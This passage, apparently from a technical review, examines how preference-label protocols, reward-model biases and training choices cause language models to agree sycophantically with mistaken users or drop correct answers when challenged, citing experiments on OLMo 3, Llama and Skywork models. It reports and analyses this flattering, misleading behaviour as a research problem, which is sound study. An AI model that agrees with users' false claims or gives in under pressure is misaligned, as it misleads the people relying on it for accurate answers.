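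In the simplest condition, annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the next, they also saw notes that a language model had written about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, the qualities the user would want in a response, and guidelines for judging that pair. The full protocol also required annotators to use a search engine for fact-checking and to have a language model run any code that needed testing. They could consult other language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

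| Labelling condition | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With task notes and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Liu and colleagues had annotators label a different subset of pairs in each condition because they worried that people would remember their earlier choices. The three subsets had similar mixes of tasks, but when the researchers trained a reward model on each one before the experiment, the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from the simplest condition is smaller than that, so it may not reflect any improvement in the labels. The notes and guidelines added another 0.7 points, which is barely larger than the difference between subsets. The full protocol added 2.1 points more, which the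 choice of subset probably can't explain.

Randomly assigning different annotators to the three conditions would have let the researchers use the same pairs throughout and prevented practice from affecting the result. If the annotators worked through the conditions in order, they may have become better at the job by the time they reached the full protocol.

Liu and colleagues report one score for each condition, so the results don't show how much a different random seed would change them. Another of their experiments, in which human annotation raised the starting score by 2.3 points, gives a rough idea. If those annotators also followed the full protocol, both experiments measured the same gain, and their results differ by 0.9 points. Human checking in this pipeline can also filter out pairs, so a stricter protocol may have changed both the labels and the set of pairs the reward model learned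 from.

The experiment can't separate the effect of search engines from that of language models, because annotators received both at once. Language models working without annotators probably wouldn't have produced the gain, since in the other experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, which the researchers say could be due to randomness in training.

The score's main limitation for sycophancy is that it averages general benchmarks of reward-model quality, such as correctness, safety and resistance to differences in style. None of these directly measures whether the reward model favours answers that agree with a mistaken user. Skywork-Llama-8B, the strongest of the finished Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested, still favoured such answers on 31% of questions.

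The full protocol could plausibly reduce or increase sycophancy. Required fact-checking should reduce self-agreement. But the notes describe what the user would want, which might encourage annotators to choose the response that pleases her. The language models that annotators consulted might also add their own bias, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such models often choose sycophantic responses.

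If Liu and colleagues still have the three reward models from this experiment, they could test them for sycophancy without collecting new preference labels. They could compare the three models' reward gaps and cave rates on items with known answers, using the reward models trained on the original subsets to account for differences in the data. If the full protocol reduced both measures by more than the models trained on the original subsets differed, researchers could run a new experiment in which one group of annotators uses search engines and another uses language models, to find out which tool helped.

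## Why better labels can leave the reward model biased

A developer can pay for search tools, see label accuracy rise, and still train a reward model that scores agreement above correction. At least five causes could produce this result. One follows from a theorem about an idealised reward model. The evidence for the other four comes from experiments in related settings, because nobody appears to have traced any of the five by changing an annotation protocol. Any number below without a source is invented.

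### A few lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones

Label accuracy counts how many labels are right. Reward training instead fits how strongly raters prefer one response to the other on each pair. Shapira and colleagues capture the difference in a mixed-pair bias statistic, B. Take a prompt on which the user is wrong, and let P be the share of raters who choose the agreeing response in a given mixed pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

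B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over the mixed pairs for that prompt

The average weights each response by how often the base model produces it, so rare responses have little effect. Other choice models use a different function in place of the log-odds.

Their Theorem 4 shows that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof uses the fact that the training loss on a pair is smallest when the reward model's predicted probability equals P. Under the Bradley-Terry model, some set of scores achieves this on every pair at once, so the best reward model does too. The reward difference in each mixed pair then equals the log-odds of P. Averaging these differences gives the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones, so the gap equals B.

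Even with unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any score to any response, as the theorem assumes, a better protocol can fail. Suppose raters at first choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on every mixed pair. Under a new protocol, they choose it 45% of the time on the 80% of pairs where the falsehood is obvious, and 95% of the time on the 20% where the agreeing response is persuasive.

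| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the majority is right | 0% | 80% |
| Individual labels that are right | 40% | 45% |
| B, from individual labels | 0.405 | 0.428 |
| B, from majority votes of five raters | 0.77 | 1.05 |

The majority is now right on four pairs in five, but the reward gap has grown slightly. The plain pairs contribute 0.8 × (−0.20) = −0.16 to the average, and the persuasive pairs contribute 0.2 × 2.94 = +0.59.

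In the last row, the developer combines votes before training. A panel of five picks the agreeing response on a persuasive pair 99.9% of the time (log-odds of 6.8). Majority voting therefore gives the persuasive pairs even more weight, and the new protocol then looks clearly worse than the old one.

The averaging can also help the developer. If raters choose the agreeing response 65% of the time on 80% of pairs and 5% of the time on the rest, agreement wins 53% of the votes, but B is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that whenever agreement's average win rate is below 100%, a small set of pairs on which it loses heavily can make B negative.

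Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score and so can't represent a cycle. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which raters choose correction D over correction C 94% of the time, C over the agreeing response B2 64% of the time, and B2 over D 98% of the time. With a fourth response included, the bias statistic is +0.316, mostly because of B2's 98% win rate over D, but the best-fitting scores give a gap of −0.066.

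Theorem 5 limits how much damage such a misfit can do. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Under the old protocol, probabilities near 60% allow a δ of 0.35, and the gap is certain to be positive as long as the average error stays below about nine percentage points. The new protocol's 95% pairs require a δ of 0.05 or less, so an average error of just over two points removes the guarantee. By the same argument, the gap is certain to be negative when B is below −ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

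The theorems are proved, but it's an open question how often real protocols leave behind a persuasive minority of falsehoods. The crowdworkers whom Sharma and colleagues tested did choose corrections less reliably on harder misconceptions. To find out how common the problem is, researchers would have to report vote shares for each mixed pair and average their log-odds, not just report the majority's accuracy. This takes large panels, because five raters will be unanimous about three-quarters of the time on a pair where 95% of raters would choose the same response, and the log-odds of a unanimous vote are infinite.

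### Perfect labels when most users are right

Suppose every label is correct and users are right in 80% of prompts. Raters then choose the agreeing response in 80% of mixed pairs. A reward model that can't check facts can only use agreement to predict these labels, so it fits them best by adding log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to the score of every agreeing response, including those that agree with mistaken users. Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the reward model can fit each prompt separately.

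Improving the labels barely changes this bonus. When 80% of users are right, the baseline raters in the earlier table of invented protocols choose the response that agrees with the user 81% of the time, which gives a bonus of 1.45. Perfect raters would raise label accuracy from 83% to 100% but lower the bonus by only 0.06.

Real reward models have learned some facts, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A reward model should add any evidence it has about a claim to the bonus, so it favours the correction only when the evidence against the claim is stronger than four to one. If it could tell true claims from false ones about as well as those baseline raters (a d′ of 1.41), then after training on perfect labels it would favour agreeing with the user in 61% of cases where the user is mistaken. That figure would be 24% if only half the users in the training data had been right.

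The bonus also raises the reward model's accuracy from 76% to 84% on prompts like those in the training data, because the people in these prompts are usually right and agreeing with them is therefore usually correct. A developer who selects reward models by their accuracy on such prompts will tend to keep the bonus.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility for datasets with many valid claims, but they didn't train a reward model to test it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, observed a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small open model, on arithmetic problems to praise the user, confirm the user's proposed solution and then work through the problem. The proposed solutions in the training data were all correct, but the model also learned to confirm wrong ones.

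In the same experiment, when the training prompts included a statement that the user was right, the model was usually less sycophantic on ordinary prompts afterwards. This suggests that the model can learn the task without learning as much of the agreement. However, the method was fragile, and worked much less well when the researchers told the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution was correct. The researchers fine-tuned the model on example responses that all contained praise, so the experiment shows that accurate data can produce sycophancy, but not how large the effect would be in a reward model.

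Two groups have planted a similar association in reward-model experiments. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used questions in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the responses, the phrase alone would add 1.39 to a response's reward. To counter this, they add a penalty to the training loss when rewards are distributed differently for responses with and without the phrase, and they report that this mitigates the bias.

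The penalty would be harder to justify for agreement in general. When most users are right, responses that agree with them deserve higher scores on average, and forcing the two distributions together would discard some of the correct information in the labels. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected with rejected, which avoids much of this problem.

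The other experiment, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), shows how much a planted phrase can reduce a reward model's accuracy. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on assistant messages, 80% of which began with "Sure, here is the response:". They later added the same opening to some test responses, both chosen and rejected. A standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than the same kind of model trained on clean data when the prompts were of a familiar kind, and 5.8 points less accurate when they were unfamiliar. The phrase signals willingness to help but doesn't endorse any claim, so the result is evidence that reward models pick up verbal habits easily, but only indirect evidence about agreement with falsehoods.

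Researchers could detect the effect directly by taking labels from an answer key and varying only the share of users who are right. If the explanation holds, the reward model should give almost no bonus for agreeing with the user when 50% of users are right, and a growing bonus at 80% and 90%. Researchers should also test claims that the reward model can't judge unaided, because the bonus has the most influence there. The cave rate leaves out most of these claims because it skips questions that the reward model gets wrong unaided.

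Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data by whether users' claims are valid and reweighting it before training. If 80% of users are right, each label involving a mistaken user would have to count four times to balance the data. 10,000 labels would then carry about as much information as 6,400 equally weighted ones, and any errors in labels involving mistaken users would also count four times.

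### Random mistakes that look like progress

Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 70% of the time, and a tiring new protocol makes them record the opposite of their choice on 20% of labels. The share of labels favoring the agreeing response falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.49, so the fitted reward gap shrinks by 42% even though the raters' judgment hasn't improved. The reward model still scores the agreeing response higher.

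This would look like progress on most of the measurements described earlier. An agreement shift of 15 points would shrink to 9. Label accuracy would rise from 30% to 38% on pairs where the user is wrong, because random mistakes help when raters are usually wrong. The problem would show up only on pairs where the user is right. If raters had correctly chosen the agreeing response on 90% of those, their accuracy would fall to 74%.

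The smaller gap may not make the policy less sycophantic. Random errors shrink other reward differences too, and a developer who notices that training has less effect may increase β, which makes the reward influence the policy more. In this example, raising β from 1 to 1.73 would cancel the whole reduction.

Random errors shrink clear differences in quality even more than they shrink the agreement gap. If raters originally chose a well-written response over a garbled one 95% of the time, the same error rate would reduce the reward difference between the two responses from 2.94 to 1.21. The agreement gap would be 29% as large as this difference before the errors and 41% as large after them.

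An older experiment supports the basic pattern. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on them. They concluded that accuracy was largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong, while predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. But the effect on accuracy varied. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to about 55%, close to guessing.

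Shen and colleagues also found that flipping labels made the reward models look better calibrated (their confidence was closer to how often they were right). On one dataset, flipping 30% of labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, so a developer can't take better calibration as evidence of better labels.

Real mistakes are rarely this random. Careless raters may favour long answers or whichever response appears first. A developer can still estimate how inconsistent raters are by repeating some pairs. The developer can also compare the agreement gap with the reward difference on pairs where one response is obviously better. If a protocol reduces both by a similar proportion, random error is the likelier explanation.

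### When few pairs involve a mistaken user

A protocol might improve thousands of labels that have little to do with whether a response agrees with the user. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 pairs, and in 1,000 of them one response agrees with a mistaken user while the other corrects the mistake. Raters label 75% of the other 19,000 pairs correctly but only 45% of these 1,000, so their overall accuracy is 73.5%.

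One protocol raises accuracy on the ordinary pairs to 80% but leaves it at 45% on the mixed pairs, so overall accuracy rises to 78.3%. Another protocol raises accuracy on the mixed pairs from 45% to 80% but doesn't change it on the ordinary pairs, so overall accuracy rises only to 75.3%. A developer who compared the overall figures would choose the first protocol, even though it doesn't reduce sycophancy.

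Figures from HH-RLHF suggest that one pair in twenty is a plausible share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 18,060 pairs, and in about 15% of them, or roughly 2,700, exactly one response received a flag for inappropriate agreement. If their original sample had 50,000 pairs, that is about 5.5% of it. The rest of the data still affects how the reward model scores agreement, because in many other pairs one response agrees more than the other.

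Suppose 4,000 of the 19,000 ordinary pairs are of this kind. The users are right or are asking about matters of taste, and raters choose the response that agrees more with the user in 65% of the pairs. A reward model that can't separate these from the 1,000 pairs with mistaken users will fit a single bonus for agreement to all 5,000. At first, raters choose the more agreeable response in 63% of the 5,000 pairs, which gives a bonus of 0.53. After the second protocol corrects most of the labeling errors in pairs with mistaken users, raters still choose it in 56%, and the bonus is 0.24.

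This effect comes from limited data and limited reward models. In the idealised setting of Theorem 4, the reward model fits every pair exactly, so mixed pairs determine the gap however rare they are. Nobody appears to have measured dilution for agreement bias, but experiments with other qualities show that the mix of pairs can matter more than their number. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on 10,000 examples from a safety-focused dataset scored higher on a benchmark than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, and that adding data sometimes lowered scores.

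The choice of pairs can change what a reward model rewards. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models for summaries on different sets of 2,000 comparisons from the same source. The model trained on a set with a range of agreement among raters predicted human choices most accurately, which is the usual measure of a reward model. But at the same point in training, its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with experts' ratings of whether a summary was factually consistent with the text it summarized, compared with 0.72 for the model trained on a set where raters mostly agreed.

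Developers should therefore count the mixed pairs with mistaken users and report accuracy on them separately. To test for dilution, they could raise the share of these pairs from 2% to 5% and 20%, while keeping the total at 20,000 and holding accuracy constant on each kind of pair. If raters usually choose the correction on the mixed pairs but the reward gap turns negative only at the higher shares, the good labels were too diluted at 2% to show their benefit.

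### A lean from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, and preference training may not overwrite everything it learned from that text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing how ten leading reward models ranked one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models were built on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love".

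The researchers found the same contrast in the language models before any reward training, by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the words. To rule out differences in preference data, they then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed only during the first third of training.

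More data helped, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group's training method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

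An inherited lean toward agreement would work against a better protocol in the same way. Suppose a reward model starts with a lean of 0.8 toward agreement, and training moves it 60% of the way to the value that the labels imply. If the old labels imply 0.3, the finished gap is 0.5. If the new labels imply −0.2, the finished gap is 0.2. The protocol reversed the preference in the labels, but the reward model still favours agreement, and only 0.3 of the 0.5 improvement has survived. (A new reward model doesn't really start with a meaningful score for agreement. The starting value stands for the features that are easiest for it to use.)

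Christian and colleagues did not test sycophancy, so applying their findings to it is conjecture. Preference data contains few hints about whether love is greater than freedom, so training put little pressure on the model to lose that difference. Many more pairs bear on agreement, so an inherited lean toward agreement might fade faster. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Updating the whole model might remove more of what it inherited.

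Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was present before preference training began. The Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had very different cave rates despite sharing a training pipeline, but they also differed in size and knowledge, either of which could explain the difference.

Researchers could test a language model for a bias toward agreeing with the user before reward training. They would take a question with one response that endorses the user's claim and one that corrects it, and measure how much the model's relative probability for the two changes when the user affirms the claim instead of denying it. This is the agreement shift, computed with log-probabilities instead of rewards. They could then train reward models from several language models on the same labels. If the models with the largest shifts before training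 still have the largest shifts afterward, that would support the idea that reward models inherit the bias from their language models, especially if the models know about the same number of the relevant facts.

### Training on the answer key

Since these causes can operate together, a developer whose new protocol has failed to reduce the reward gap needs to know whether even better labels could help. She can test this without hiring more raters by replacing the raters' choices with the correct ones on the training pairs that have known answers, then training another reward model with the same settings.

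If the gap becomes negative, the remaining label errors had kept it positive. She should look for persuasive falsehoods that still fool her raters, and check whether the protocol's apparent gains were only random error. If the gap stays positive, no annotation protocol will fix it on those pairs with that base model. She could then try balancing the numbers of users who are right and wrong, adding more mixed pairs, or starting from a different language model, changing one at a time. However, the test's reliability depends on how many training pairs have known answers. If only a tenth do, the raters' labels on the other nine-tenths may be enough to keep the gap positive.

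## What the trained policy does

How often the finished model will agree with mistaken users depends on the reward gap, but also on how often the base model agreed with them and how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained policies on labels from two human annotation protocols and compared the policies' behaviour. However, researchers have changed an automated judge's instructions, or the models that wrote the preferred responses, and measured the effects on the trained policy.

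### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Idealised training weights each response by e^(β·r(y)). From this, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much any behaviour changes. On a prompt where the user is wrong, let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects the user. Then

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

Both the covariance and Z, the average of e^(β·r), are calculated over the base model's responses. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a larger average weight, e^(β·r), than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

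change in agreement rate = p(1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where p is the base model's agreement rate, and m_agree and m_correct are the average weights of the two kinds of response.

Suppose a base model agrees with false claims 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one. At β = 5, each agreeing response gets e^1 ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a correcting one, which raises agreement to 54%. The table shows the effect of changing the gap or β.

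| Reward gap | β | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 30% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 30% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30% | 54% |
| −0.2 | 5 | 30% | 14% |

A protocol that halves the gap removes about half of the increase in agreement, but doubling β restores the full increase. The policy agrees less often than the base model only if the gap is negative.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has the most effect when the base model agrees with false claims about half the time. If the base model agreed only 2% of the time, a gap of 0.2 at β = 5 would raise agreement to 5%. The same improvement in labels can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on the base model.

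The average reward gap determines the direction of the change when training is weak, but a few responses with very high scores can reverse it when training is strong. In another invented example, the base model again agrees 30% of the time and all correcting responses score 0. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score −0.3, while the other 10% are persuasive and score 1. The average gap is −0.17, which looks like a success for the protocol. Agreement falls slightly at β = 1, to 29%, but rises to 87% at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar counterexample. Researchers should therefore look at the highest-scoring responses as well as the average.

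Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement. Whenever agreeing responses have the larger average weight, the developer subtracts

λ = (1/β) · log(m_agree / m_correct)

from the reward of each agreeing response on prompts where the user is wrong. In the first example, λ is 0.2 and agreement stays at 30%. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which users are wrong. The penalty would also hide differences between protocols: gaps of 0.2 and 0.1 would both leave agreement at 30%. Researchers comparing protocols should therefore train without it.

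### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula. Let U be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given response. That response wins only if the other N − 1 samples don't beat it, so

change in agreement rate = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile of reward is about 14 times as likely to reach the user as it was under the base model, and a response at the median almost never reaches the user.

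Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses. If every agreeing response scored even 0.001 higher than every correcting one, best-of-4 would raise agreement from 30% to 76%, and halving that gap would not change the result. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting responses overlap, so the effect depends on the size of the gap relative to other differences in reward. A protocol that shrank all reward differences by the same factor would not change which response is selected.

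A few persuasive falsehoods can also make the result depend heavily on N. With the lopsided scores from the earlier example, best-of-4 lowers agreement from 30% to 12%, but best-of-16 raises it to 39% and best-of-64 to 86%. A test at N = 4 would therefore be misleading about a product that used N = 64.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether their measured reward gaps predict the direction of the change. For each prompt, they sampled N ordinary responses from a different model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

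This is useful evidence because the reward gap, measured on deliberately one-sided responses from one model, predicted what happened to ordinary responses from another. It supports using the gap as an early test of a protocol. But the experiment didn't compare reward models trained on different labels, so it doesn't show that any protocol changes the gap.

A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The gap was positive on only about 30% to 40% of the prompts, but a minority of prompts can raise the average if their gaps are large. For example, if 35% of prompts had a gap of 0.2 and the rest had a gap of −0.05, overall agreement at β = 5 would rise from 30% to about 35%.

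Sharma and colleagues found more mixed results in 2023, when they optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2 using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. As optimisation became stronger, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this may be because the reward model also rewarded many other qualities. A protocol could likewise reduce one form of sycophancy and increase another, so testing the policy for only one form isn't enough.

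Sharma and colleagues also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful responses. Best-of-N with this version produced more truthful responses than with the original. Both versions had the same parameters and training labels, so the original could already detect some falsehoods that it didn't penalise enough. This suggests that some of the problem is the criterion a reward model is given. Guidelines might have a similar effect on raters who know the truth but prefer a pleasant answer, although prompting a reward model is a poor proxy for giving a person instructions.

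### Changing the feedback or the judge's instructions

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training.

The case suggests that changing the source or weight of feedback can visibly change a deployed model. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the feedback, because no otherwise identical model was trained without that feedback. The feedback was also author-coupled if it came from users reacting to answers to their own questions, but the case includes no comparison with independent raters.

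Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on instructions, using a language model as the judge. They searched 3,602 values that assistants express in conversation for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Another language model, Claude Opus, then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. The request for rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics plainly encouraged it. The rubric emphasising social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

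The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps under each rubric. At each step, the model wrote several responses to a prompt and the judge scored them. Training then favoured responses that scored above the group's average, with the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This division removes the scale of the reward, so if the judge rewarded only agreement, halving the reward gap would not affect training, unlike in the idealised example above.

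Each policy responded to about 3,300 prewritten messages from users whose claims were invalid, contested or unverifiable. Policies trained on rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of responses, compared with 37.89% for a neutral rubric and 36.93% for rubrics that suppressed them. The gap between emphasis and suppression was 2.95 percentage points, with emphasis adding about two points to the neutral rate and suppression removing about one. The neutral rate is the more relevant baseline for comparing annotation protocols, because few developers would choose instructions that discourage supportiveness.

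The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It also grew throughout training:

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap hadn't levelled off when training ended, so its final size depends on how long the researchers trained the policy. Two protocols could look nearly identical after a short training run and differ clearly after a longer one.

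The direction of the effect is well supported for these 20 values. The emphasised rubric produced more inappropriate agreement in every pair, which would happen about once in a million times if each pair were a fair coin toss. However, each of the 40 rubrics was used in only one training run. The bootstrap intervals for individual rubrics come from resampling the test messages, so they show how much a result depends on those messages, but not how much it would change if training were repeated with another random seed. Taken together, the 20 pairs partly make up for this, but the ranking of individual values is uncertain.

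The size of the effect doesn't generalize to all instructions, because the researchers chose values likely to produce it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly selected values, some gaps were positive and others negative.

The test messages also contained no claims labelled as valid, so a policy that had learned to resist every user would have looked like an improvement. Adding valid claims would show whether the trained policy had learned to do this.

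The experiment suggests that written guidelines for human raters are worth testing, and shows that well-meant wording can backfire. An instruction to reward supportive answers might lead raters to prefer validation over correction. But people may interpret "supportive" more sensibly than the judge did, or ignore the guideline when they know the user is wrong. The effect of a human guideline on the policy could therefore be smaller or larger than three points.

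In a separate test of 14 models, the researchers put a short profile matching the user's persona directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points, more than twice the gap between rubrics. This comparison is rough because the models and training differ, but it shows why researchers must test every policy with the same context. Otherwise a difference in stored user information could hide the effect of a protocol.

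### When neutral-looking preferences make a model give in

In the next experiment, training on preference labels made a model more likely to abandon correct answers, even though the labels look good by the standards of known-answer testing. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved after each training stage).

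The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions and then challenged its answer, for example by saying "That's wrong! Try again." They used 11 such challenges, none of which suggested a different answer. They measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer on 1,000 questions that all 49 models and checkpoints had initially answered correctly.

OLMo 3 switched 12.5% of the time after instruction training and 31.6% of the time after preference training with DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers left the rate almost unchanged, at 33.0%.

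The preference data contained very few examples resembling this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a factual point in just 11 pairs. In those 11, the two responses didn't differ in whether they gave in to the user.

Blank and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the user's stance. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed the user's premise, it was the preferred response 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. By the earlier formulas, these rates give a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of about 0.05, so the labels separated true premises from false ones well, with almost no bias toward agreeing with the user. The result depends on the judge's accuracy, but it does not support the idea that the model learned from labels that rewarded false agreement.

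#### What the labels identified

Part of the cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. About half of the preference pairs had no judge, and the preferred response always came from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B. In nearly all the other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse responses from those written by a pool of 23 models.

When one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

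r(y) = log(p_preferred(y) / p_rejected(y))

where the two probabilities are those that the models give to response y. DPO then makes the policy more like the preferred writer and less like the rejected one, including in habits that no single pair reveals. Qwen3-32B switched 13.6% of the time under challenge and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%, so giving in could be one of those habits.

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained the same instruction-trained OLMo 3 checkpoint on responses from 15 pairs of models. The log ratio of the switch rates of the two models in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' switch rates. The table shows six of the pairs.

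| Preferred writer | Rejected writer | Preferred writer's switch rate | Rejected writer's switch rate | Trained model's switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
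| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |

(Blank and colleagues give the result for the first pair as 35% in their text and 38.1% in their table of results.)

The OLMo 2 pairs are especially useful because their larger model switched less often than the smaller one. Preferring the smaller model produced a higher switch rate, as the explanation predicts. But the last two rows don't fit the explanation well. The two Llama models had nearly equal switch rates, and Qwen3-14B switched slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet the trained model's rate rose by 9 to 12 points from 12.5%. Some other difference between larger and smaller models probably contributes too.

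Reversing the original Qwen labels lowered the switch rate to 0.6%, which is strong evidence that the labels affected the behaviour, but it is not a practical fix. The model's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels, partly because some long answers reached the length limit before giving a choice. The model also still switched 81.7% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option.

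Changing the training method didn't solve the problem. Six alternatives to DPO that also contrast preferred with rejected responses produced switch rates of 32.4% to 44.5%. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses produced a rate of 21.3%, so the contrast accounted for much of the effect.

#### Why filtering failed

The researchers then tried to find and remove the pairs responsible. They averaged the change in the model's internal activity from before to after preference training, which gave a direction associated with giving in. They calculated a similar direction for each preference pair, from the difference between its preferred and rejected responses, and removed the pairs whose directions best matched the first one. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, using this method to filter out 30,000 pairs had reduced a different unwanted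 behaviour by 63%.

They also tried to select the most harmful pairs. They instructed a model to yield to social pressure and looked for pairs where this instruction made the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Training on the top 25,000 pairs made the model at most three points more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000.

The amount of data mattered more than which pairs were in it. Training on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models gave these results:

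| Preference pairs | Switch rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The influence seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Auditing individual labels, however carefully, would probably miss it.

These results don't contradict the theorem that the mixed-pair bias statistic determines the sign of the reward gap. That theorem concerns prompts on which the reward model has fitted raters' choices. Here, the training data contained almost no challenges to earlier answers, so the model's behaviour under challenge came from generalisation.

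#### Human raters and the writers they prefer

This experiment did not compare human annotation protocols, but the mechanism could affect them. Suppose raters compare a strong model with a weak one, and search tools help them recognise accurate answers. They may then choose the strong model in 85% of pairs instead of 70%. The labels become more accurate, but they also better indicate which model wrote each answer. If the strong model gives in more easily when users object, training on these more accurate labels could make the policy more sycophantic.

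Developers could reduce this risk by taking both responses in each pair from the same model, or from models that are about equally sycophantic. Using a pool of many writers may also help. OLMo 3's switch rate rose to 21.1% with only the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, compared with 38.1% for the pairs from the two Qwen models.

In a second model family, Tulu 3, training lowered or raised the switch rate depending on which models wrote the responses. Training on Tulu 3's original preference data, in which GPT also judged responses from a pool of models, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, training raised the rate to 27.0%. A protocol tested on only one set of responses might therefore give a different result on another.

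### Why two studies of OLMo 3 disagree

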